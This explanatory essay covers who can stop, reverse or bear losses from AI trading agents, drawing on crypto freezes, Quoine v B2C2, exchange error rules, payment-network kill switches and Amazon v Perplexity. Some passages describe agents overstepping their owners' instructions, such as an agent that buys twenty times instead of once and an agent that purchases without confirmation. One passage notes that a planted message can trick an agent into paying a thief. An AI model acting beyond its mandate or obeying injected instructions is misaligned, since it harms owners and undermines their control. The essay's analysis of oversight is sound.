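Freezing the stolen funds didn't return them to the victims. Mysten Labs, the company that developed Sui, proposed code that would let a recovery transaction go through without the thief's signature, but withdrew it within hours, after protests. Cetus then asked for a vote.

Under the terms in Sui Foundation's *Cetus incident response onchain community vote*, validators could vote for up to seven days from 27 May, and voting could end early after two. The Foundation excluded its own stake, and validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The upgrade they approved let a chosen address act in the thief's place for only two specified transactions, so the power would end once used.

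The money went to a wallet that required four of six signatures to make a payment. Cetus, the Foundation and the security auditor OtterSec held two keys each. OtterSec was to check that each payment matched the public plan, but Cetus and the Foundation together could have approved payments without it. The Foundation promised to sign only if other signers could not. It had also agreed to lend to Cetus, so it had a financial interest in the recovery.

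Cetus reopened on 8 June. The Defiant's *Cetus Protocol Relaunches, Restores Over 50% TVL After $220 Million Exploit* (2025) reports that Cetus used $7 million of its own money and a $30 million loan from the Foundation, and aimed to restore 85% to 99% of depositors' losses. Most depositors were therefore much better off than if the validators had done nothing.

Chainflow voted yes but thought the process too rushed. Validators had as little as 48 hours to decide, inform their supporters and give them time to move their stake if they disagreed. Chainflow asked Sui to develop rules before the next emergency. Marc Zeller, who leads governance at the lending protocol Aave, was more hostile. Blockworks quotes him as writing that Aave would never launch on Sui.

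Validators on Sui could halt an agent in the same way, since they can ignore its address as easily as a thief's, but they are unlikely to coordinate at short notice over one owner's $10,000. The freeze also depended on everyone agreeing that the transactions were theft. An agent that misreads its instructions still sends transactions its owner authorised it to make, and the validators cannot know what the owner meant.

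#### Arbitrum's council

In April 2026, a smaller group, Arbitrum's Security Council, used a similar power to freeze 30,766 ETH after a $292 million theft from Kelp DAO. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued the frozen ETH at about $71 million. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council changed a core contract to impersonate the thief's address, moved the ETH, and restored the original contract in the same operation. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the ETH.

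Members who replied on the forum mostly approved, but several asked for published rules on when the council may do this. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council could have impersonated any address. The council later removed the function, but the power that made it possible, upgrading the contract, remains.

### Hyperliquid and the JELLY contract

The administrators of Sui and Arbitrum were dealing with other people's losses, but in March 2025 Hyperliquid's administrators intervened in a market where their own platform's vault was losing money.

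Hyperliquid is an exchange for perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let people bet on a price with borrowed money. Users can deposit money in its HLP vault, which trades with other customers and takes over positions the exchange has to liquidate. On 26 March, HLP held a large bet against a little-traded token called JELLY. cryptonewz (2025) reports that a trader bought JELLY aggressively on other exchanges, where small purchases could move the price a long way. HLP's unrealised loss reached $13.5 million.

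Hyperliquid's validators then voted to remove the JELLY contract and close every position in it. Price feeds from other exchanges showed about $0.50, but the contract settled at $0.0095. This turned HLP's loss into a profit, and customers who had bet that the price would rise lost money.

Suppose a customer's agent had bet on 100,000 JELLY at two cents each. The position would have gained 48,000 dollars at a price of 50 cents, but it would have lost 1,050 dollars at the settlement price, even if the agent had followed its instructions perfectly.

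Somebody had pushed the price up artificially, so the 48,000 dollars were not a fair measure of what the customer deserved. Hyperliquid's foundation also promised refunds, except to addresses it had flagged. The Defiant's *Hyperliquid to compensate JELLYJELLY traders and strengthen risk protocols* reports that the foundation recalculated the positions at $0.037555, which would have turned the customer's loss into a gain of about 1,760 dollars. But the people who ran the exchange chose both prices after the event.

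The vote was not very independent either. Blockworks reports that five validators belonging to the Hyper Foundation held more than half the stake. HLP's depositors could keep the profits in ordinary times and expect the validators to limit their losses in a crisis, a protection other traders did not have. The Blockworks article repeats the term "validator put" for this arrangement, after the put option, a contract that protects an investor against a fall in price.

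Some of Hyperliquid's defenders said that it had followed its published rules. According to Unchained's *A $12M Dessert*, one user explained that the validators had received a request to vote on the settlement price. Others doubted that the validators had decided for themselves, because the vote happened so quickly. A platform that changes the outcome of trades may also have to defend itself in court, as the Singapore exchange Quoine did after it reversed trades with its customer B2C2.

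Hyperliquid soon changed the procedure. According to AMBCrypto, validators vote on the blockchain under the new system, and the exchange automatically removes a contract once enough stake supports removal. This makes the vote easier to observe, but the conflict of interest remains because four of the foundation's own validators tested the system.

### How much power an administrator should have

The best argument for a powerful administrator is that it can act quickly, even when the owner is asleep. It may also have powers that owners lack. Individual depositors in Cetus, for example, had no way to freeze the thief's addresses.

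An administrator can also see patterns across accounts. In a sell cascade like those on DX Terminal Pro, the owner of one vault sees an ordinary sale, while an administrator watching all the vaults can see that many are selling at once. The administrator can therefore spot a faulty model update before any single owner has lost enough to notice, but can't tell from the pattern alone whether the selling is an error or a sensible reaction to bad news.

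Power over every account is also valuable to anyone who can capture it. Knight and Nelson (2022), in *Solana DeFi platform votes to reverse 'emergency powers'*, report that voters at Solend, a lending protocol, approved emergency powers in June 2022 to take over the account of a very large borrower who was close to a forced sale. The borrower had not stolen anything. The voters cancelled the decision a day later, after an outcry.

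Anyone who can declare an emergency can skip the process that normally gives others time to object. In February 2025, for example, Sky's voters passed an emergency proposal that made it easier to borrow against MKR. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* describes the proposal as a strategic voting manoeuvre by Sky's founder, Rune Christensen. Supporters said it was necessary for security, while critics objected to the speed and the lack of transparency.

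Conflicts of interest can also make an administrator too slow to stop an agent. A platform that charges a fee on each trade earns more from a faulty agent that trades constantly than from a sound one that trades less often. The platform may also hesitate to acquire or use the power to stop agents if having that power could make it liable for their losses.

Rules that owners and administrators agree on beforehand can reduce the need for judgement in a crisis. Elem and Talmon describe the Credible Layer, a system in which a protocol's developers list states that should never occur. The network simulates each transaction first and drops any that would cause one. Linea, another network built on Ethereum, adopted the system in January 2026. A vault could use such a rule to stop an agent from spending more than 500 dollars in a night. Elem and Talmon write that the system produces no false positives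 "by construction", but that is true only if the rule is right. If the owner later wanted to spend 600 dollars but forgot to change the rule, the network would block the trade.

### Payment networks as a kill switch

Most agents, including those that trade on a blockchain, depend at some point on ordinary money. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton (2025) suggests using this dependence to control them. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England and published the idea on Bank Underground, the Bank's staff blog. The proposal does not represent the Bank's policy.

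Denton notes that software is hard to switch off when it may be running on many machines in several countries. Governments can try to control AI earlier, by monitoring the chips developers use to train it, but this does little about a model already in use. An agent that can pay is much more capable, since it can hire people, buy advertising or rent computers to copy itself onto. If it relies on Visa, Stripe or SWIFT (the network through which banks send each other payment instructions), cutting off its access could act as "a de facto 'kill switch'".

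Payment networks suit this purpose because there are few of them and they can already observe and block transactions. Laws on money laundering and sanctions require financial firms to do so. Denton lists five rules that governments might add for agents:

- registration of the wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the software connections through which agents reach financial services
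- limits on what agents may buy, or on the number and value of their payments
- procedures for flagging unusual payments and passing them to somebody for review
- powers, arranged in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

The rules would apply only to agents and would not change people's own access to their money. Denton leaves open who should be in charge. A central bank might hold the powers that concern financial stability, a consumer regulator might keep the register, or a government could create a new authority.

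The kill switches that the Bank itself is exploring, according to Computer Weekly, would halt trading, whereas Denton's would cut off an agent's payments.

In the overnight example, Visa and SWIFT would have had nothing to block, because the owner had already put $10,000 into the brokerage account and the agent spent it on shares without making any card or bank payment. A payment network is better placed to stop purchases like one Denton mentions, in which OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user to confirm.

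A network also has to identify which payments come from agents. That is easy when the agent has its own card number, as Robinhood's customers can arrange. If an owner gives the agent an ordinary card, its purchases look like the owner's, and blocking the card stops the owner's purchases too. Registration would help with honest owners, but someone planning to misuse an agent would have little reason to register it.

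#### Agents that don't use banks

Opening a bank account requires proof of identity, but a crypto wallet needs only a private key (FinTech Weekly, 2026). The article quotes Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the crypto exchange Binance, as predicting that agents will make a million times more payments than people and will make them in crypto.

Denton replies that most economic activity still involves regulated firms, and that even crypto users need an exchange or a similar service to turn their tokens into ordinary money. Denton also expects a few large firms to dominate crypto, as in other networks.

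That reply is convincing for an agent that must eventually pay rent or wages. It is weaker for an agent that earns tokens and buys computing from sellers who accept them, because that agent doesn't need a bank. The sellers may need one, but a government would then have to act against them, and they may not know what the agent is doing.

Many crypto payments, however, have an administrator. Elem and Talmon list cases in which Circle and Tether, which issue the most widely used dollar tokens, blocked particular addresses. An agent that pays in USDC therefore depends on Circle even if it has never had a bank account. Some blockchains can also freeze funds themselves. The security lab of Bybit, a crypto exchange, examined 166 blockchains and found 16 that already could (Bybit, 2025). Elem and Talmon add that another 19 could introduce the ability with fairly small changes. An agent that holds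 the native currency of one of the remaining 131 would be very hard to stop.

#### Sound agents that lose their access

A payment network that monitors millions of agents would cut off many sound ones by mistake, even with a good detection system. Suppose one agent in a thousand is malfunctioning, and the system catches 95% of the faulty agents but wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. Out of a million agents, it would flag 950 faulty ones and 9,990 sound ones, so about 91% of the agents cut off would be sound.

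If a payment network blocked agents' payments, some owners would only have to buy their groceries themselves, but others could lose a lot of money. An agent that trades with borrowed money may need to add cash quickly to avoid a forced sale, so a block could cause the loss that the network meant to prevent.

Cutting off an agent would do much more harm than holding an unusual payment until the owner confirms it. A limit on the total value of payments would also contain a faulty agent without requiring the network to identify it. Both the hold and the limit are closer to the milder rules on Denton's list than to a kill switch. An immediate block on all payments makes more sense when an agent is clearly helping to commit a crime, or when thousands of agents start to malfunction together.

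#### Concentrated power

Denton's proposal is practical because there are few payment networks, but for the same reason an owner excluded by one may have few alternatives. If several networks used the same blacklist, a single error could exclude the owner from all of them.

Governments could just as easily use a system built to stop faulty agents to cut off the agents of a political group or a foreign competitor. Denton borrows the idea of financial "chokepoints" from Farrell and Newman, who study how control over international networks gives states power over others.

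Denton argues that governments could relax the rules if fears about agents prove exaggerated. They might, but whoever runs the system would have a reason to keep it and could cite a long period without incidents as evidence that it works. If the powers expired automatically, the government would have to explain why it still needed them. Owners would also need a quick way to appeal, since an agent locked out for three weeks may lose its positions.

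## When a platform halts or reverses trades against the owner's wishes

Reversing an agent's trades is more likely to end in court than locking the agent out, because a reversal takes away something the owner already had, while a lockout prevents trades the agent might have made next, which are hard to value. The best-known judgment on a reversal is Singapore's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*. The cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cancelled thirteen trades in 2017, and B2C2, the trading firm that had gained from them, sued. Chief Justice Menon (2020) wrote for four of the five appeal judges.

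### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine both ran the exchange and traded on it. Its Quoter Program copied prices from other exchanges and used them to place orders that customers could trade against. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several systems but forgot to update the Quoter Program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders to exchange ETH for bitcoin (BTC). Quoine's staff got no error message, because the setting that triggered one was off.

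Over the next six days, customers used up most of the orders that remained. By the night of 19 April there were so few that the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ETH from Quoine, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, as customers who might be unable to repay. The software began buying ETH for them at the best price on offer, without warning them or checking that they could afford it. It spent about 3,000 BTC on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5 BTC.

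B2C2 was offering the best price. Its program normally calculated prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 BTC for 1 ETH in case there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 BTC. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ETH, worth about 12 BTC, for 3,092 BTC.

At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, with strong encouragement from Pulsar, and took the bitcoin back.

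### Why the reversal broke the contract

Under Quoine's terms, once the exchange had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this clause bound only its customers. Menon disagreed, partly because the sentences before and after it limited Quoine's liability, which would have made no sense if the passage did not apply to Quoine.

Four weeks before the trades, Quoine had also posted a statement of risks on its website, including a sentence that reserved the right to cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". The trial judge in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019) found that this sentence had never become part of the contract, and the appeal judges agreed. Quoine could change its terms without customers' consent, but customers needed a reasonable way to learn of the change. Quoine had only uploaded a page that looked like a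 summary of risks.

Even if Quoine had announced the clause properly, it would not have helped, because Menon read it as covering only prices that the exchange's system had garbled. B2C2's program had quoted exactly the price Boonen gave it. Quoine's reading would have let an exchange review other people's bargains and cancel any it found unreasonable, which Menon thought could not be right.

The trial judge left B2C2 to claim damages. Bitcoin's price had risen so much by 2019 that the judge thought ordering Quoine to hand over the coins would be too harsh. Quoine won one point on appeal, where the judges decided that it did not hold customers' bitcoin on trust and compared the balances to bank deposits. If an agent trades through an exchange with similar terms, its owner has a claim against the exchange but doesn't own any particular coins, which would matter if the exchange went bankrupt.

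### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Quoine's main defence was that the trades were a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side misunderstood a basic term, such as the price, and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at either firm knew the trades were happening, so it was hard to say who could have known about a mistake.

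Menon solved this by looking at what the programmer, Boonen, knew and intended. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so B2C2's program could only do what Boonen had written it to do. The judges asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and intending to profit from that mistake.

The trial judge had found that Boonen did not. The fallback was mainly meant to keep the program running when it had no prices to work from and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had also lowered it twice, first to 50 BTC and then to 10.

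Knowledge a programmer gains after writing the program can also count, up to the moment of the trade. If Boonen had heard about the Quoter Program's failure on 15 April and left B2C2's program running to profit from it, B2C2 might have lost the case.

The law scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judge's version of this test as unrealistic, because it expected a programmer to have known about a mistake that had not yet happened. Menon replied that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not its details. In any case, Menon did not think that Pulsar and Tomita had misunderstood the price. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, and a mistake of that kind does not make a contract void.

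#### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let the reversal stand. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. The answer was clear from Boonen's email at 6.15, which showed that Boonen had seen at once that something had broken. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and did not believe that traders who use them agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

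Mance would have protected innocent third parties who had bought the bitcoin in the meantime. B2C2's program had sold slightly under a third of it, on nine exchanges, before Quoine reversed the trades. B2C2 did not argue that the trades should stand because of those sales.

The dissent gives the fairer result in this case, because B2C2 had done nothing to earn about 3,080 BTC. The majority's approach makes outcomes easier to predict, which matters because traders need to know quickly whether they can resell what they have bought. Quoine could also have avoided the dispute by writing a clear cancellation rule and telling its customers about it. Mance replied that the law of mistake exists largely for people who failed to write such a term.

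### Trades that nobody programmed

Menon's test is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote down the price at which it should trade, and the agent may respond differently to the same situation another time. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

Suppose an agent finds ETH for sale at 1/200 of its usual price, notes in its record that the seller has probably made an error, and buys. The owner, the agent developer and the model provider know nothing about it. A court that considered only what people knew would let the trade stand, even though the contract would have been void if a human trader had written the same note.

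Menon's judgment does also count what "the person running the algorithm" knew, and for an agent that person would often be the owner. An owner who told the agent to look for other people's pricing errors would probably know enough to lose the trade, while one who only told it to make money would not. Singapore's courts also treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, so an owner who expected the agent to exploit errors and avoided reading its records could lose the trade too. Mance's test would be simpler to apply because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have seen, whoever or whatever made the decision.

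Neither test helps the owner whose agent bought the same stock twenty times overnight, because the agent was mistaken about what the owner wanted, not about the terms of the trades.

### How American exchanges cancel trades

American stock exchanges avoid most arguments about knowledge by publishing rules on "clearly erroneous" trades. They file these rules with the SEC before using them. Nasdaq's Rule 11890 covers an obvious error in a trade's terms, such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. A member broker normally has 30 minutes after the trade to ask for a review. Exchange staff then compare the trade's price with a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before the problem.

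After 2010, exchanges adopted thresholds of 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for those above $25 and up to $50, and 3% for those above $50. These doubled outside regular trading hours. Price bands now block most trades that would exceed these thresholds during regular hours, so reviews matter mainly at other times or when the bands fail. Wider thresholds apply when an error affects many stocks at once.

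Exchanges have sometimes set the threshold after the event. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash, a figure they chose that evening. An investor who had bought at 61% below the earlier price lost the shares, but would have kept them had the purchase been at 59% below. Hyperliquid's validators created the same problem when they picked a settlement price for JELLY after the event.

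When Knight Capital's program malfunctioned in August 2012, the exchanges applied a published rule on cancelling erroneous trades. Because the errors affected so many stocks, the rule set the threshold for cancellation at a 30% price move, which only six of the 154 stocks had reached. The exchanges cancelled the trades beyond the threshold in those six, and Knight had to accept the rest. This was painful for Knight, but the firms on the other side could tell from the rule which trades they would keep.

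A similar rule would have let Quoine cancel B2C2's trades, since 250 times the market price is far beyond any of these thresholds. A customer's request would have come too late, because the trades took place around midnight and Boonen didn't notice them until 6.15. But exchange staff can also begin a review themselves, in exceptional cases as late as the start of regular trading the next day.

The overnight purchases would not qualify, because every order was for the right stock at the market price. The owner could not ask for a review either, because only a member of the exchange can do that. A retail customer has to notice the problem and persuade the broker to request one within half an hour.

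#### When a reversal creates a new loss

An owner can still lose money under published rules even if the agent did nothing wrong. Suppose an agent buys 100 shares at $40 during a brief crash and sells them at $100 after the price recovers. The exchange then cancels the purchase but not the sale. The owner gets the $4,000 back but has now sold 100 shares without owning any. If the price has reached $110 by the time the agent buys them back, the apparent profit of $6,000 becomes a loss of $1,000.

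The short deadline for reviews reduces this danger because agents and people have less time to trade on a purchase that is later cancelled. The agent also has to detect the cancellation. If it has already resold what it bought and relies on its own list of trades without rechecking the account, its records will wrongly show that it owns nothing and owes nothing.

#### What an exchange pays when the fault is its own

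Exchanges also write rules that limit what they owe if their systems fail. Under its rules, Nasdaq is generally not liable for losses from using its systems, but it may pay its members limited compensation for certain failures. On Facebook's first day of trading, in May 2012, Nasdaq's systems failed to confirm many orders for hours. A program at the Swiss bank UBS sent orders again when no confirmation came, and the bank ended up with far more shares than its clients wanted. UBS put its loss at 349 million Swiss francs. With the SEC's approval, Nasdaq set aside $62 million for all the firms affected.

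UBS's program had much the same weakness as the overnight agent, but it repeated orders because the exchange had not confirmed them, rather than because an instruction was ambiguous. An owner who lets an agent resend unconfirmed orders should not expect the exchange to cover the resulting losses.

American courts also give exchanges immunity from private claims for damages when they act as regulators. In *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq* (2005), a federal appeals court used this immunity to reject a trading firm's claim over trades that Nasdaq had cancelled in one company's shares. The SEC supervises the exchanges in return, reviews their rules and can penalise them. A broker, a crypto exchange or a vault administrator generally cannot claim this immunity and has to rely on its contract, as Quoine did and as Robinhood would if a customer challenged its terms.

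### Shutting out an agent the owner has authorised

An administrator can also prevent unwanted trades by refusing to deal with an owner's agent at all. The closest litigation is about shopping. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can buy things on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store.

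Amazon initially won an order on 9 March 2026 barring Perplexity's agents from its systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The judge relied on an earlier case in which Power Ventures had kept sending messages through Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the user was accessing Amazon and the assistant was a tool. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and receives instructions back, so Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The ruling is narrow, and the court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman's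 blog, 2026). The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the August ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint on 21 September. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have agreed to.

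At this stage of the case, Amazon therefore could not use the hacking law to ban Perplexity's assistant, but the ruling did not require Amazon to let agents in. A broker is in a stronger position than a shop because it has a detailed contract with each customer and every order passes through its systems. It can probably refuse an agent its customer has chosen, as long as its terms allow this. It would need a much better reason to stop the customer from logging in and selling the shares without an agent.

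Platforms can exclude an agent most easily when it identifies itself. Perplexity chose not to send the signal that would have shown Amazon an agent was active, and Amazon now makes a similar complaint about Muse. If brokers excluded agents without good reason, developers would be tempted to disguise them as people, and a broker could then no longer find all the agents affected by a faulty model update. Platforms that supply their own agents may be particularly tempted to exclude competitors' agents. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, and Perplexity has accused Amazon of using the lawsuit to suppress a rival.

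### A rule for stopping, restarting and reversing

A simple rule would settle most of these conflicts: either the owner or the administrator may stop an agent, only the owner may restart it or withdraw the money, and nobody may reverse a trade except under rules published beforehand. Either party should be able to stop the agent because a mistaken stop usually costs less than letting an out-of-control agent keep trading. Restarting the agent and withdrawing the money need the owner's consent because they put the money at risk again.

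The rule works well for the overnight purchases. The broker could stop the agent after the third identical order, and the owner could decide in the morning whether to restart it. The broker could not undo the three purchases, which is fair to the sellers, who had done nothing wrong.

It also covers an administrator that keeps an agent running after the owner has asked to stop it. A platform that earns fees from each trade could not delay the stop until it had finished an investigation, or switch the agent back on because it believed the owner was panicking. The owner may well be panicking and may lose money by stopping, but it is the owner's money, and the platform can send a warning.

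Some cases need a more careful version:

- **A fault that affects other people.** If a bad model update makes thousands of agents sell the same token, an owner who restarts one of them adds to the damage. An agent stopped by the platform should therefore restart only when the platform has lifted its block and the owner has agreed. The platform should have to give a reason for the block and review it within a fixed time.
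- **A stolen key.** On a blockchain, a thief with the owner's key looks exactly like the owner and could withdraw everything. A short hold on withdrawals to a new address would help, though it would also delay an honest owner who was in a hurry.
- **A shared vault.** If any depositor could stop the agent, a competitor could put in ten dollars and halt it for everyone. A single depositor should be able to leave, while stopping the agent should take a vote or a decision by the vault's manager.
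- **Theft.** Under a strict ban on unpublished reversals, Sui's validators could not have recovered the money stolen from Cetus. A court order could serve as an exception, but a court may take weeks to act and may have no power over an anonymous thief.

The rule has a larger gap for loans, because it does not mention forced sales. A broker that has lent money to an owner must be able to sell the owner's holdings when they no longer cover the loan, even if the owner objects. Pulsar's experience shows why the terms for forced sales also need limits. If Quoine's software had rejected trades priced more than 10% away from the price on other exchanges, it would have bought nothing from B2C2 that night.

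The rule fails most clearly when the stop itself creates the danger. Suppose an owner gives an agent 10,000 dollars, and the agent borrows another 30,000 to buy 40,000 dollars of ETH. It is about to sell ETH futures worth the same amount, which traders do to offset the risk and earn the difference between the spot and futures prices. The platform sees a large purchase in a small account and stops the agent between the two orders. If ETH then falls by 10%, the owner loses 4,000 dollars, or 40% of their own money. If the platform had waited a few seconds for the second order, the owner would have lost almost nothing.

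A stop that still accepts orders to reduce a position might not solve this. Selling the futures opens a new position, so a filter that checks each contract separately would reject the sale. The platform would have to measure the risk of the whole account and accept any order that lowers it. It can't do this if the agent holds the ETH on one platform and sells the futures on another, because neither administrator can see both accounts.

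The owner can limit the damage by having the agent build the position in small steps. If the agent bought 5,000 dollars of ETH at a time and sold the matching futures before buying more, a stop would leave at most 5,000 dollars unprotected, and the same fall would cost at most 500 dollars.

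## Losses that fall on the owner, and payments that must be refunded

An agent spends its owner's money, so the owner bears any loss unless a contract or a law makes somebody else pay. Such a rule seldom exists for trades but often does for card and bank payments, because the law normally requires a bank to refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. It is less clear whether a customer has authorised a purchase that an agent made against instructions.

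### Why an agent's acts count as the owner's

In law, an agent is somebody, such as a stockbroker, who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. The Duke law professor Deborah DeMott has written that agentic AI "lacks capacity to be an 'agent' in a common law agency relationship", as quoted by Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Software is not a legal person, so it can't consent, owe a duty or pay damages.

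That mostly hurts an owner who wants to disown a trade. A principal can sometimes reject a deal that a human agent had no authority to make, and can sue the agent for disobeying, but an owner can't sue a program. The law also tends to treat the program as a tool, so whatever it does counts as the owner's own act.

The main American statute on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under the Massachusetts version, in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The drafters explained that when a company's computer orders goods because stock is low, the company itself has placed the order. They also foresaw that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition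 of "electronic agent".

Cahill's *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), a law firm's briefing on agents in decentralised finance, reports no known case in which a court squarely applied the Act, or the similar federal law, to an AI agent. Both laws date from a time when programs behaved predictably. Cahill still advises owners to assume that they could bear all the consequences of what an agent does, and not to count on owing less if it disobeys them.

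Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, but an owner can still argue that the contract is void for mistake, as Quoine did in Singapore. The Act also doesn't apply to a transaction to the extent that certain other commercial laws govern it, including those on investment securities and wire transfers. For an agent at a broker, the customer agreement therefore matters more than the Act.

Another part of the Act protects people who make a mistake when dealing with somebody else's program. If a customer buying from an owner's agent types 1,000 instead of 100 and the agent offers no chance to correct the error, the customer can cancel by reporting it promptly, returning the goods and keeping no benefit. The protection covers only human errors, so an owner whose agent orders 1,000 instead of 100 can't use it.

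Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue from principle for a similar position. Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, and AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so people could escape responsibility by delegating to them. To prevent this, they would judge the people who use AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care. Someone whose program made a contract for them could not then object that they didn't know what it was doing. Ayres and Balkin are proposing how the law should develop, and are concerned mainly with harm to other people rather than an owner's own losses.

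A good practical reason to hold owners to their agents' trades is that a seller can't see what the owner told the agent. If owners could cancel any trade their agent made by misunderstanding instructions, the owner of the overnight agent could wait until morning, keep all twenty purchases if the stock had risen, and cancel nineteen of them if it had fallen, leaving the sellers with the loss.

The rule is harder to defend when the owner could not have prevented the error. The only party able to fix the fault may have been a developer who chose a bad prompt or a provider who changed the model. That is a reason to let the owner claim the loss from that party afterwards, but it doesn't justify taking money back from a stranger who sold some shares.

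#### England and Canada

English law starts from the same place. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a 1971 case about an automatic ticket machine, the contract was between the driver and the company that ran the car park, and the machine was only their means of making it, according to Solicitors Journal.

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published its final statement on harm caused by AI, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that existing principles can deal with such harm without a special framework. AI has no legal personality in English law, so any liability must fall on a person or a company. The statement doesn't bind courts, and there is no known decided case directly on point, according to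 Solicitors Journal.

A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay after its chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, Better Markets reports. The tribunal rejected the airline's defence that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own actions. This was an easier case than that of an individual who connects an agent to a brokerage account, because the individual has much less control over the software than an airline has over its own website. But the airline's argument would be no better if the individual made it.

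### Four kinds of loss

Who finally bears a loss depends on how it came about:

| Kind of loss | Example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor trade within the mandate | The agent buys the stock it should, and the price falls | Owner |
| Misread instruction | The agent buys twenty times instead of once | Owner, who may have a claim against a company that built or supplied the agent |
| Act beyond the mandate | The owner forbids options and the agent buys them | Usually the owner, unless the other side knew of the limit |
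| Outsider's interference | A thief steals a credential or tricks the agent | Often the bank, for a card or bank payment; usually the owner, on a blockchain |

**A poor trade within the mandate** is an ordinary investment loss. If the overnight agent had bought $500 of stock once, as intended, the owner would still have lost about $90. In the United States, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, but only when a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) points out that neither a fall in price nor a trade the customer didn't intend is a case of missing assets. Under the brokers' terms, the customer bears both kinds of loss.

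**A misread instruction** cost the same owner another 1,710 dollars. The sellers can keep that money because contract law generally holds a party to what it appeared to agree to, and twenty valid orders looked as if the owner intended to buy twenty times. The owner's only realistic chance of recovering the money is a claim against the company that supplied the agent, if there was one.

Such a claim is hard to judge when the instruction left something out. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the American law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every condition the user set but is almost useless. The user could argue that any human assistant would have understood that the ticket had to be usable. The company that supplied the agent could reply that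 nobody can list every condition in advance, and that the user accepted this by choosing an agent that books without asking.

**An act beyond the mandate** breaks a limit that the owner set. With a human agent, the outcome would depend on apparent authority, meaning whether the principal had led the other side to believe the agent had permission. Cahill notes that this test is hard to apply to a program that connects with only a key, because it is unclear what the owner has communicated to anyone. On a stock exchange, the buyer and seller don't know each other, so the seller has no way to learn that the owner had banned a certain stock, and the trade stands. A shop that received a copy of the owner's limits and ignored them would be in a much weaker position.

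The difference between these last two kinds can depend on a few words. "Buy 500 dollars if the price drops 5 per cent" does not rule out a second purchase, so the overnight agent's second purchase was a misreading. If the owner had added "and spend no more than 500 dollars tonight", that purchase would have been beyond the mandate. The owner would still have had to pay the sellers, but would have had a much better case against a supplier.

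**Interference by an outsider** can happen in two ways. If a thief steals the credential and makes a payment, the owner can deny having made it. If the thief instead plants a message that gets the agent to pay the wrong account, the owner's own agent makes the payment with a valid credential. For bank payments, the law may treat these cases differently, which can determine who bears the loss. On a blockchain, the owner usually loses the money either way unless somebody can freeze it.

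### The tip that emptied a wallet

On 22 February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger on X a few hundred dollars of a cryptocurrency token and sent its entire holding of that token instead. Its owner, Nik Pash, worked at OpenAI. He explained what had happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

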